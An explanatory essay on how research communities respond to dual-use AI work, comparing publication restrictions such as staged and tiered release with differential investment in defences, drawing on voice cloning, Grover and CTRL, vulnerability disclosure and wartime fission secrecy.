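# Publication Restrictions and Differential Investment as Responses to Dual-Use AI Research

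## What are publication restrictions and differential investment?

Publication restriction and differential investment are two ways a research community can respond to work that helps both people who want to do harm and people who want to prevent it. A publication restriction is any limit on releasing a paper, method, code, dataset or trained model, whether researchers choose it or a law imposes it. Differential investment means directing funding, people and research agendas towards work that lowers a risk faster than other work raises it. Biologists, cryptographers and nuclear scientists have long argued about restrictions. AI researchers began debating them seriously in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text-generating model GPT-2.

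### One method, two kinds of user

A voice-cloning model takes a short recording of a person's voice and reads any text aloud in that voice. OpenAI developed one, Voice Engine, in late 2022. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) reported that one 15-second sample was enough, and that doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute had used the model to restore the voice of a young patient who lost her fluent speech to a vascular brain tumour. The doctors took their sample from the audio of a school-project video.

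Criminals have used the same capability for fraud. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) cite a case in which thieves used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI attributed losses of more than US$5 million in 2025 to "distress scams", in which the caller uses a relative's cloned voice.

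Dual-use research produces results that people can use directly for both benefit and serious harm. The definition requires direct use because almost any advance eventually helps criminals. A faster chip helps them only after many further steps, whereas a scammer can use a cloned voice in a phone call immediately. Misuse means deliberate harmful use, so it excludes accidents, such as a speech model misreading a drug dosage to a patient, which raise different problems.

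The patient and the fraudster both want the model to produce a convincing voice from very little audio, and it is hard to see how an engineer could improve it for only one of them. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, call this the conflation problem, meaning that a field's ordinary goals may be usable as weapons once someone achieves them.

### What researchers can withhold

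A laboratory can release some parts of a machine-learning result and withhold others. Ovadya and Whittlestone sort the parts by the kind of adversary they help, while Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether each kind of user lacks insight, skill or money. The table combines the two accounts and applies them to voice cloning.

| Part | Who gains most from it | In voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | People who had not thought of it; if the insight is deep, also expert groups that had nearly reached it | The knowledge that seconds of audio suffice, or that a cloned voice would improve a phone scam |
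| Detailed method | Skilled teams that can rebuild a system but would not have invented it | A paper on the architecture and training |
| Code | Programmers who could not write the system from the paper; experts could | Training and inference scripts |
| Data | Groups with some technical ability but no first-rate researchers | A large collection of transcribed speech |
| Trained weights | People who cannot afford to train the model | The downloadable model file |
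| Access to a running model | People with little skill, or with only a passing motive | A website with a text box and an upload button |

Researchers who withhold an idea to prevent misuse can also weaken the case for defences against tools built on it. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that publicity about voice-cloning scams may alert scammers who had not considered them, but may also persuade telephone companies to make number spoofing harder.

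A developer keeps much more control over a model by hosting it than by releasing its weights, though the two look similar to an ordinary user. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. A company that hosts the model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close accounts.

Laboratories can also release part of a model and withhold the rest. In July 2025 Kyutai, a French research laboratory, released a text-to-speech model that can imitate a voice from a ten-second sample. Kyutai withheld the component needed for cloning "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai, 2025). This component, the voice embedding model, converts the voice in a recording into a form the speech generator can use. Users received a library of ready-made voices instead.

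Voxtral TTS, which the French company Mistral released in March 2026, has a similar gap. The model needs as little as three seconds of reference audio (Liu et al., 2026, *Voxtral TTS*), but the public weights lack the encoder that cloning requires (vLLM, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*). Mistral offers custom voices only through its own platform (Slator, 2026, *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*). Whatever the motive, this arrangement makes misuse harder and also leaves the company with something to sell. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, want established procedures for release decisions so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. They note that researchers already make these decisions partly on practical and commercial grounds.

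### From full publication to non-disclosure

Full publication means releasing every part of the research to everyone at once. It is rarer than the field's reputation for openness suggests. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or laboratories always publish fully runnable systems. The opposite extreme is non-disclosure, which the Manhattan Project came close to. Most of the options under debate fall between these extremes and vary in content, timing and audience.

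The simplest restriction is delay. A laboratory can fix a release date in advance, as computer-security researchers commonly do to give a software maker time to repair a flaw. It can also review the decision at intervals (Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest every two months as an example), or wait for an event, such as another group publishing the same technique. Staged release divides the delay into steps. The laboratory releases a weaker model or a partial result, watches for misuse, and then moves to the next stage.

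Tiered access gives vetted users more than the public gets, and the vetting can be as informal as an email. A University of Washington team built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, for research on defences. The team at first sent the larger model's weights to researchers who wrote to ask for them, then released them to everyone several months later. OpenAI set stricter terms for Voice Engine. It gave access to a small group of partners, who needed the original speaker's explicit consent, could not let individual users create their own voices, and had to tell audiences that the speech was synthetic. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored use. Ten weeks after announcing the preview, it published *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), which explains how the model works, but kept access to the model limited to its partners.

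It is easier to release research openly than to restrict it again afterwards. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which a capability becomes much harder to deal with once it is easy to use and has proved profitable to criminals. Microsoft openly released *VibeVoice*, a model that can synthesise up to 90 minutes of speech with four speakers, on 25 August 2025. It removed the text-to-speech code on 5 September, after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but anyone could have copied the code in those eleven days. The project's page continued to list a link to the weights, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation in 2026.

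A laboratory's position on this range depends partly on its field's disclosure norm, the shared expectation about what to publish, when, and to whom. These norms differ enough that one field can condemn a disclosure that another considers respectable. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a computer security researcher who published a weakness in master-key locks in 2003. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because their customers could not fix the locks by downloading a patch.

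### Differential investment

Withholding a voice-cloning model does not by itself make a bank or a grandparent harder to deceive. Differential investment addresses this by funding defenses, which might include detectors that work on poor telephone audio, ways to trace where a recording came from, or identity checks that do not depend on the sound of a voice.

The instruments are mostly familiar. Grants pay for work that no company has a commercial reason to do. Prizes pay only for results, so they suit goals that judges can test, such as a detector's error rate on voices that were not in its training data. Compute, meaning time on large clusters of processors, lets university groups study models they could not otherwise afford to run. Hiring commits people to a subject for years. A conference track gives researchers publication credit for work that the main programme might overlook. A shared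 research agenda, which is a public list of open problems ranked roughly by priority, helps separate groups divide the work.

Investment is differential if it advances defenses more than the capabilities they guard against. General funding for speech research does not qualify, even if some of it reaches detection, because it may advance voice cloning just as fast. Defensive work can also have spillover, meaning that it helps attackers or speeds up risky capabilities. For example, a forger with a copy of a public detector can test fakes against it until one passes.

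The contrast between the two responses comes from the conclusion of Shevlane and Dafoe's paper. Nearly all of the paper is about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, but in the conclusion they add that disclosure norms "are not the only tool" and that the research community can "differentially invest" in the most socially beneficial projects and trajectories. They discuss this in two sentences and do not compare the tools. Socially beneficial projects also include some that do not lower risk, such as restoring a patient's voice, which does not protect anyone from fraud.

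The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a wider principle in 2002, differential technological development, under which societies should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Later writers often call it differential technology development. The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, and both restriction and investment are ways to influence that order.

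Ovadya and Whittlestone had made a related point in 2019. They doubted that release practices were necessarily the most important part of reducing misuse, and drew attention to how conferences, journals, funders and job interviewers influence researchers' choice of directions. They also noted that much machine-learning research produces general capabilities, so a field cannot simply decide to build only the beneficial ones.

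The two responses often overlap. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers could prepare defensive tools alongside a risky result and publish the tools more freely than the rest of the work. In the post announcing the restricted preview of Voice Engine, OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication and called for faster work on tracing the origin of audio. But OpenAI recommended these steps to others and committed no money to them in the post, so the post is better evidence of restriction than of investment.

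### What a fair comparison must measure

Supporters of either response can make it look good by choosing what to count. A fair comparison needs to include at least how much misuse each response prevents, how much delay it gains, what benefits it gives up, and how much cooperation it requires.

Prevented misuse is the hardest to establish, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Crime statistics cover only what happened. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to detail AI-related scams, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) put the totals for all such scams at 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. In business email compromise, where criminals pose as executives or suppliers to redirect payments, iTnews reported that the FBI attributed just over $30 million to AI-written emails and voice cloning together.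 The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts all losses from that crime at about $3.05 billion, so the AI-related share is around 1 per cent. The true share may be higher, because victims who never noticed that a voice was synthetic cannot report it. None of these totals is broken down by the model that the criminals used, so they cannot show what any one laboratory's restraint achieved. They also cannot establish counterfactual possession, meaning whether the criminals would have had the knowledge even without its publication.

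Delay is easier to define. Let $t_A$ be the date when attackers gain a capability and $t_D$ the date when defenders have protection in place. If protection comes later, the exposure period is

$$E = t_D - t_A.$$

Restriction is meant to delay $t_A$, and investment is meant to bring $t_D$ forward. But withholding a model may also delay $t_D$ if the people building detectors needed it, and spillover from defensive research may bring $t_A$ forward. A year's delay in which nobody builds defences postpones the exposure period without shortening it, which is why Whittlestone and Ovadya say the value of delay depends on whether it allows time to build them.

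The relevant delay is also the one attackers face, and they can turn to other suppliers. Kyutai withheld voice cloning in July 2025. Its *Text-to-speech* page says that by January 2026 it had released a smaller model that clones a voice from any audio sample on the user's own machine, so the delay at that one laboratory was about six months. But in Kyutai's own 2025 benchmark, another voice-cloning system, CSM, scored higher than Kyutai's model on similarity to the original English speaker, 82.5 against 77.1. The delay across the field was therefore presumably shorter than six months, and perhaps close to nothing.

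The benefits lost under restriction include help for patients whose doctors were not among OpenAI's partners and scrutiny of the work by outside researchers. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that restriction could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups and nations. Investment also causes a loss, though a less visible one, because the same money and people would have produced other research.

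The two responses differ most in the kind of cooperation they need. A restriction weakens with each capable group that ignores it, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tell researchers to ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This test is sensible, but it does not explain how the rest of the field would come to agree. By contrast, a single funder can pay for a voice detector without rivals' agreement, but the detector will protect people only if telephone companies and banks install it.

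## When does publishing a result help attackers more than defenders?

A published result reaches attackers and defenders together, so its effect on misuse depends on which group learns more from it and which can do more with what it learns. Shevlane and Dafoe call this comparison the offence-defence balance of knowledge. They borrow the term from international relations, where it refers to the relative ease of attack and defence, and apply it to single items of knowledge. Their framework covers only the effect on deliberate misuse, not economic growth, scientific progress or the other benefits of openness, so a result could increase misuse and still be worth publishing.

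### What attackers gain

Publication does not help an attacker who would have had the knowledge anyway. Attackers might acquire it through their own research, which depends on their expertise and money, or get it from other attackers. Once one criminal group has worked out a technique and started selling it, it hardly matters how many others could have discovered it alone.

Attackers also have to understand and apply what they read. Some do not follow research at all, and others understand a paper but lack the skills or equipment to use it. How much they need beyond the publication depends on the attack. A thief may need only working code that exploits a software flaw, whereas a paper on a virus is of little use without a laboratory and people who have practised the techniques.

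These two conditions explain why actors of middling capability gain most. Suppose an actor of capability $c$ could apply a published result with probability $a(c)$ and would have found it alone with probability $b(c)$. If everyone who could discover the result could also apply it, publication raises the actor's chance of being able to use it by

$$a(c) - b(c).$$

Both probabilities rise with capability, but $a$ rises first, because following a published method is easier than inventing one. The difference is largest for attackers of intermediate capability, perhaps a fraud ring with two competent programmers. It is small for a novice, who can't follow the method even once it is published, and for an intelligence agency, which can invent it without help. Shevlane and Dafoe show this in a diagram and call the middle range the "Goldilocks zone".

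Publishing a result can help even first-rate groups of attackers if it is so difficult that almost nobody could have found it. It can also help attackers with very little skill if the result is easy enough to use. People who argue about publication tend to consider only one kind of attacker, but Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the whole population of wrongdoers counts. In the debate over text generators, for example, state propagandists could plausibly have built their own, but many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power than a state.

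Knowledge produced for one side can also help the other, a property called transferability. Defensive research can spill over to attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that search software for vulnerabilities, which may help malicious actors find ways in. Research on attacks can also help defenders, because a precise description of a software flaw shows the programmer what to change.

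### What defenders gain

Publishing a result helps defenders less the more they would have known without it. Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that defenders against AI misuse often know a good deal already, because many of them are large platforms, such as Facebook, with their own research staff. Publication can still warn defenders, which is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one an attacker will find, but redundant when there is a single obvious way to misuse the technology.

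A warning also has to lead people to work on the problem, and there is some reason to doubt that they will do so unprompted. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the attack and defence papers cited in reviews of AI security. Across 16 reviews with 1,162 classified citations, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 1.24 to 1. In another 21 surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15. Citations are a rough measure of effort, one good defence may answer many attacks, and Zhang does not argue that the numbers should be equal. But the counts suggest that defence gets less attention than attack, so a researcher who publishes an attack may not be able to rely on others to supply the defence.

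Even a large effort fails if no defence is available. A superficial change can fix some weaknesses, but others are part of the system's basic design. Sometimes defenders can detect an attack but cannot stop or deter it. Any defence must also reach the people at risk. A company can update its website for every visitor at once, but replacing hardware or changing how people deal with each other requires each person or firm to decide separately.

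### Software, pathogens, uranium and locks

Nearly every factor favours disclosing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, since this is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think disclosure often favours defenders, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

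Publishing research on how to make a pathogen has fewer of these advantages. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so defenders cannot count on a paper about them leading to a vaccine. The case for publishing is stronger if doctors could have an effective treatment within a reasonable time. Two virology papers that look equally alarming may therefore differ in how much they help attackers relative to defenders.

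Uranium enrichment is the extreme case. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan each more able to destroy the other's cities, without giving either an adequate defence. Civil defence planners need some basic facts about the bomb, such as the size of the explosion, but they do not need to know how to make a bomb or a centrifuge to build better bunkers. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge, however, that the spread of nuclear weapons can also deter attacks.

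Shevlane and Dafoe use master-key locks as an example of a weakness that is costly to fix, but the case is harder to classify than their account suggests. Matt Blaze of AT&T Labs, whom locksmiths called irresponsible, showed that anyone with one key and access to its lock could make the master key for the whole system. In *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, Blaze (2003) conceded that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. But he published because attackers already seemed to have the method. He had shared it privately with locksmiths, police and security specialists for some months, and he went public after seeing evidence that the details were circulating in the underground.

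Blaze (2003) wrote about the reaction in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, a separate essay. He had heard that the lock industry had known of the weakness for more than half a century without warning its customers, and people had found internet postings up to 15 years old that explained how to make master keys. He added that resistant designs had existed but died out in the market because buyers did not know they needed them.

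If he is right, burglars and locksmiths both knew the method and only the customers did not. Whether defenders would have known it without publication then depends on whether customers count as defenders. His claim that earlier disclosure would have solved the problem is weaker. By his own account, the resistant designs were not widely used and did not suit every purpose, and a landlord who learns of the flaw still has to pay for new locks. The locksmiths' case for secrecy was also weak, because most of their angry letters complained both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish.

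### Social habits are harder to patch than code

AI misuse often resembles the lock problem more than the software problem. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is especially prone to interfere with social life because it automates activity that used to require a person. A system that can talk, write or play poker can take a person's place on the telephone, in product reviews or in online poker games. The thieves who imitated a chief executive's voice exploited the assumption that a voice belongs to the person it sounds like. That assumption is useful and deeply ingrained, so it can't be replaced as quickly as software can be updated.

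In response to worries about text generators, some researchers proposed warning people that more of what they read may be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this is much of a defence, because constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information as well. Automatic detection has practical problems too. To detect fake voices, a telephone company might have to monitor calls, pay for large amounts of computation and accept some false alarms.

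They tentatively conclude that publication will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They also allow for institutional and behavioural remedies, some of which may be cheap. For example, a firm can require staff to call back on a known number before making a payment, which works however good the voice imitation is. The firm needs to know that voice cloning exists, but it doesn't need the architecture, code or weights, so this remedy supports publicising the risk much more than publishing the method.

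### A worked illustration

A small model shows how the factors combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Take a group of attackers who could use a result if they had it, and let

- $q$ be the share of them who would have the knowledge without publication,
- $d$ the chance that defenders would have it without publication,
- $s$ the chance that an effective defence exists,
- $r$ the share of targets that adopt the defence.

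Assume that publication informs everyone, and that harm is proportional to the share of attackers who have the knowledge multiplied by the expected share of targets without protection. After publication every attacker has the knowledge and a share $sr$ of targets is protected, so harm is $1 - sr$. Without publication only $q$ of the attackers have it, but the defence arrives only if defenders know of the problem, so harm is $q(1 - dsr)$. Publication lowers harm when

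$$1 - sr < q(1 - dsr).$$

| Example | $q$ | $d$ | $s$ | $r$ | Harm if withheld | Harm if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.497 | 0.145 |
| Voice imitation | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.264 | 0.850 |

Publishing the software flaw reduces harm by about 71 per cent. Publishing the voice-imitation method raises harm to about 3.2 times its previous level.

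Dividing both sides by $1 - dsr$ gives the share of attackers who must already have the knowledge for publication to lower harm. This share is about 17 per cent for the software flaw and 97 per cent for voice imitation. The argument that attackers would have the knowledge anyway therefore supports publishing the software flaw even if it is true of only a minority of attackers, but it supports publishing the voice imitation result only if it is true of nearly all of them. If no defence exists ($s = 0$), as with nuclear weapons, or if defenders already know everything ($d = 1$), the required share is 100 per cent and publication cannot lower harm.

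The model's most serious omission is time. A patch that 90 per cent of users eventually install may have reached very few of them on the day attacks begin, so $r$ depends on the date. The model also treats publication as all or nothing, although a laboratory can release a warning and withhold the code. It holds $s$ fixed, but publication might recruit people who find a defence or might show attackers how to evade one. It also holds the group of attackers fixed, but an easy tool brings in new ones. Finally, attackers choose their targets, so protecting 90 per cent of users will not prevent 90 per cent of attacks if attackers move on to the unprotected users.

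### The case for releasing Grover and CTRL

The teams that released large text generators in 2019, after OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, thought openness favoured defenders. The University of Washington's Grover is the best evidence for this view, because its makers tested it both as a weapon and as a defence. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate the trustworthiness of propaganda articles on a three-point scale. The human-written originals scored 2.19, and Grover's rewrites scored 2.42.

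The team then adapted Grover to detect its own output. After training on 5,000 Grover articles and as many real ones, the largest version distinguished machine-written from human-written news with 92 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for the best existing detectors. Grover's output is detectable because the generator, to avoid nonsense, picks each word only from the most likely ones, for instance those that together make up 96 per cent of the probability. Human writers eventually use a word from outside that set. If each of their words had a 96 per cent chance of falling inside it, less than 2 per cent of 100-word passages would stay inside it throughout. A detector that assigns words similar probabilities to the generator's can therefore detect that the unlikely ones are missing.

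Rowan Zellers, who led the work, argued for release in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He thought the danger was limited for the moment, because the generators could not write news of human quality and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. He also thought that withholding the model would not stop a serious adversary. The largest Grover model cost about $35,000 to produce, including $10,000 for collecting the data, and a well-funded group could train a bigger one. Defenders, though, needed the weights to study realistic attacks and build detectors. Zellers considered letting researchers query a hosted model without seeing its weights, but expected that this would either fail to prevent misuse or hamper work on defences.

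According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's caution because he thought text generators were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL, a text generator with 1.6 billion parameters, he accepted that people could misuse it and gave this as a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to information security, where researchers need access to tools to expose malicious uses and guard against them.

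In the technical paper *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) argued that voluntary moratoriums had historically proved inadequate for governing technologies with so many uses. Instead, they had experts at the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil society groups, review the release beforehand, and they worked through scenarios of malicious use. They also published a code of conduct and asked users to report by email what they were doing with the model. They acknowledged that the code had no legal force. Propagandists are also unlikely to report their own use of the model.

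One of Grover's results supports openness particularly well. A defender facing a new adversary may have only a few examples of that adversary's text. A detector trained on 16 to 256 articles from the largest Grover model did little better than chance, with accuracy around 50 per cent. Adding articles from a smaller Grover model raised accuracy to around 78 per cent. A public generator can therefore supply training material that defenders could not otherwise collect. The smaller model had 355 million parameters, less than a quarter of the largest model's size, so the result also supports releasing a weaker model and withholding the strongest one.

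Much of the gap between 92 and 73 per cent came from model size. The Grover detector that scored 92 per cent had 1.5 billion parameters, and no rival had more than 355 million. When Zellers and colleagues tested a Grover detector of that smaller size against the largest generator, it scored 79.5 per cent, while a detector built on GPT-2 scored 70.1. The smallest Grover detector scored only 71.3 per cent. This weakens the argument about replication, because if serious adversaries will train larger models than Grover, defenders who rely on the public version will have the smaller model and lower accuracy.

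Attackers can also use the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe cite another experiment in which the Grover team ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those that got past it. These articles were harder to detect, unless the team trained the detector on many of them. An attacker who has downloaded the detector can filter articles this way in private, while defenders see the surviving articles only once they circulate. Shevlane and Dafoe consider this a reason not to make the detector freely available. However, Zellers and colleagues found that generating many texts and selecting among them did not work well for very long texts, so the method may suit fake reviews better than full news articles. Their project page, *Grover* (2019), warns that the detector is not a panacea and that its accuracy might fall in practice.

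Zellers's claim that the danger was limited also depended on the weaknesses of 2019 models. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a paper by the family of methods likely to follow from it. Critics of OpenAI's caution had said that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer for a disinformation campaign, but within months users could steer both Grover and CTRL by specifying, for example, a headline or a style.

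### If someone else will publish anyway

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same result, or that their paper adds little to what is already available. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude both arguments from the calculation. They want researchers to choose a rule for the whole field, because the arguments hold for each group only as long as the other groups publish. If ten laboratories are close to a result, each can correctly say that its silence would change nothing, and all ten will publish. Likewise, a hundred papers could each make a trivial contribution to a serious capability.

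The model above gives a second reply, which does not depend on anyone's adopting a common rule. Let $P$ be the harm after publication, $W$ the harm if everyone withholds, and $p$ the chance that another group publishes. A laboratory that withholds can expect harm of $pP + (1-p)W$, so its restraint reduces harm by

$$(1 - p)(P - W).$$

A high $p$ shrinks this number but cannot make it negative if publication is harmful. With the invented figures for voice imitation and $p = 0.9$, restraint reduces expected harm from 0.85 to about 0.79, or by 7 per cent. The likelihood that someone else will publish therefore makes the decision matter less for misuse, but it does not make publishing safe. It can still justify publishing when restraint has serious drawbacks, for instance if patients would lose a useful tool in return for a 7 per cent reduction in expected harm.

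A field-wide rule for withholding results also needs very high compliance. Suppose nine other groups have the result and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of withholding it. The chance that at least one publishes is $1 - 0.8^9$, or about 87 per cent. Even at 98 per cent compliance, it is about 17 per cent. A researcher who follows the rule while others ignore it gives up the benefits of publication and does little to delay the result's release.

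Shevlane and Dafoe's reply is convincing when the rival group belongs to the field and could help set its norms, but weaker when the rival is a state laboratory or a company that academic norms will not influence. They count independent discovery by attackers because researchers cannot prevent it, so it seems they should also count publication by groups beyond the field's influence. A sensible test would count all rivals except those who might follow a common rule.

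Zellers argued for release but also recognised the need for a common rule. He had vetted more than 30 research teams before giving them the largest model. In The Gradient, he called the vetting far from ideal, partly because his group had invented the criteria alone and the next group might choose different ones. He suggested that reviewers might vote on whether to release a model's weights, and that norms should discourage releasing attacks without defences.

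### When AI finds the flaws

Shevlane and Dafoe's favourable view of software disclosure depends largely on two conditions: software makers can produce and spread patches quickly, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaws themselves. Newer AI systems affect both. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that the fixed cost of developing an attack is much the same whether a program has a thousand users or a billion, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. AI agents lower that cost, which makes obscure and badly maintained programs worth attacking. More attackers would then find flaws in these programs without help, which favours disclosure, but the programs are also the least likely to have anyone available to write a patch.

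A patch can itself reveal the flaw it fixes. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack users who have not updated. *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that this has traditionally taken considerable expertise and often days or weeks, and that AI agents could reduce both. According to *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judges that AI will almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation.

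In the software example above, publication lowers harm only if more than about 48 per cent of users have the patch when attackers strike. If AI helps attackers strike sooner, fewer users will have it by then. But if AI also raises from 60 to 90 per cent the share of attackers who would find the flaw without the publication, the threshold falls to about 13 per cent. Whether AI strengthens or weakens the case for disclosure overall is therefore an empirical question.

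Studies disagree on whether attackers are exploiting disclosed flaws faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses the Zero Day Clock, a public dataset of 3,549 flaws paired with exploits, and reports a median time to exploit of zero in 2025, meaning that at least half of the exploited flaws were exploited no later than the day of disclosure. This median covers only flaws that had an exploit, so it does not mean that attackers use most flaws on the day they become public. The paper accepts that the data do not prove AI was the cause, since the decline began before AI agents arrived. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have affected vulnerability research, finds no noticeable shortening of the time from disclosure to attack. Different data sources may explain part of the disagreement. *SoK* relies on the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws with reliable evidence of an attack,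 while the Zero Day Clock also draws on collections of exploit code.

Repairs have kept pace so far. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, *SoK* found that the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. For outside reports about Google's Chrome browser, the median fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to 36–45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16–26 days.

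AI also changes what defenders would know without publication. In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms, which could not obtain the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix reported ones. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4 per cent of the US firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms' share.

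The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws, while Mosk found no change in the number that attackers exploited. This supports the view that disclosure helps defenders when a fix comes with it, although attackers might never have found or wanted some of the additional flaws. Outside researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, so some of the benefit may have spread to firms without access. Mosk could observe when vendors issued fixes but not when users installed them, and in the model above, installation determines whether publishing a software flaw reduces harm.

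## How well has withholding research worked?

Withholding a dangerous result reduces misuse only if it keeps the result from people who would misuse it, and for long enough to matter. Physicists, patent officials, cryptographers, virologists and AI laboratories have tried withholding research, with widely varying success.

### Fission research, 1939 to 1945

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, asked colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear chain reactions more than three years before anyone discovered uranium fission. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also considered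 secrecy alien to science.

The discovery of fission in December 1938 made the question urgent. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if each split releases enough new neutrons, they can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote about this to Frédéric Joliot, who led a nuclear physics group in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. As Weart describes the letter, Szilard wrote more tentatively that physicists might need to take steps and that he would cable if they agreed on any. Weeks passed without a cable. Meanwhile Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments without mentioning secrecy. In mid-March Joliot's group published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

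Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, then asked the journal to hold them. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted it could keep important results from military experts.

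Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, attributes this to one letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Joliot's first cable complained that a similar American result was already in the press, though that result concerned a harmless side effect of fission. But Weart, drawing on private papers and the French team's recollections, found several other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group expected nuclear power long before nuclear weapons, and needed to publish first to win money for developing it. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees loosely affiliated with Columbia were promoting. They also expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

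On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. In Germany, two groups of scientists wrote to the authorities. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government, and the French work may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. Publication helped start weapons research on both sides of the coming war. Silence would have delayed the German programme by an unknown amount, because the chemists who discovered fission worked in Berlin.

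A second attempt, in 1940, went better. Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. He had also suggested paying young physicists for the papers they did not publish, because withholding work was a bigger sacrifice for people who had not yet established their reputations. The government declined to act, and an admiral told the physicists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then arranged for journal editors to send potentially sensitive papers to a committee of scientists, which circulated them by post and decided which to hold. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. *The Smyth Report* describes the scheme as purely voluntary and very successful, and it was still nominally in force in June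 1945.

Two of the withheld results could have mattered a great deal. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons enough to split more uranium. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but complied when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked as well. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, got too high a figure, probably because their graphite was impure, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The other result was in a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton, which predicted that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissile element, plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

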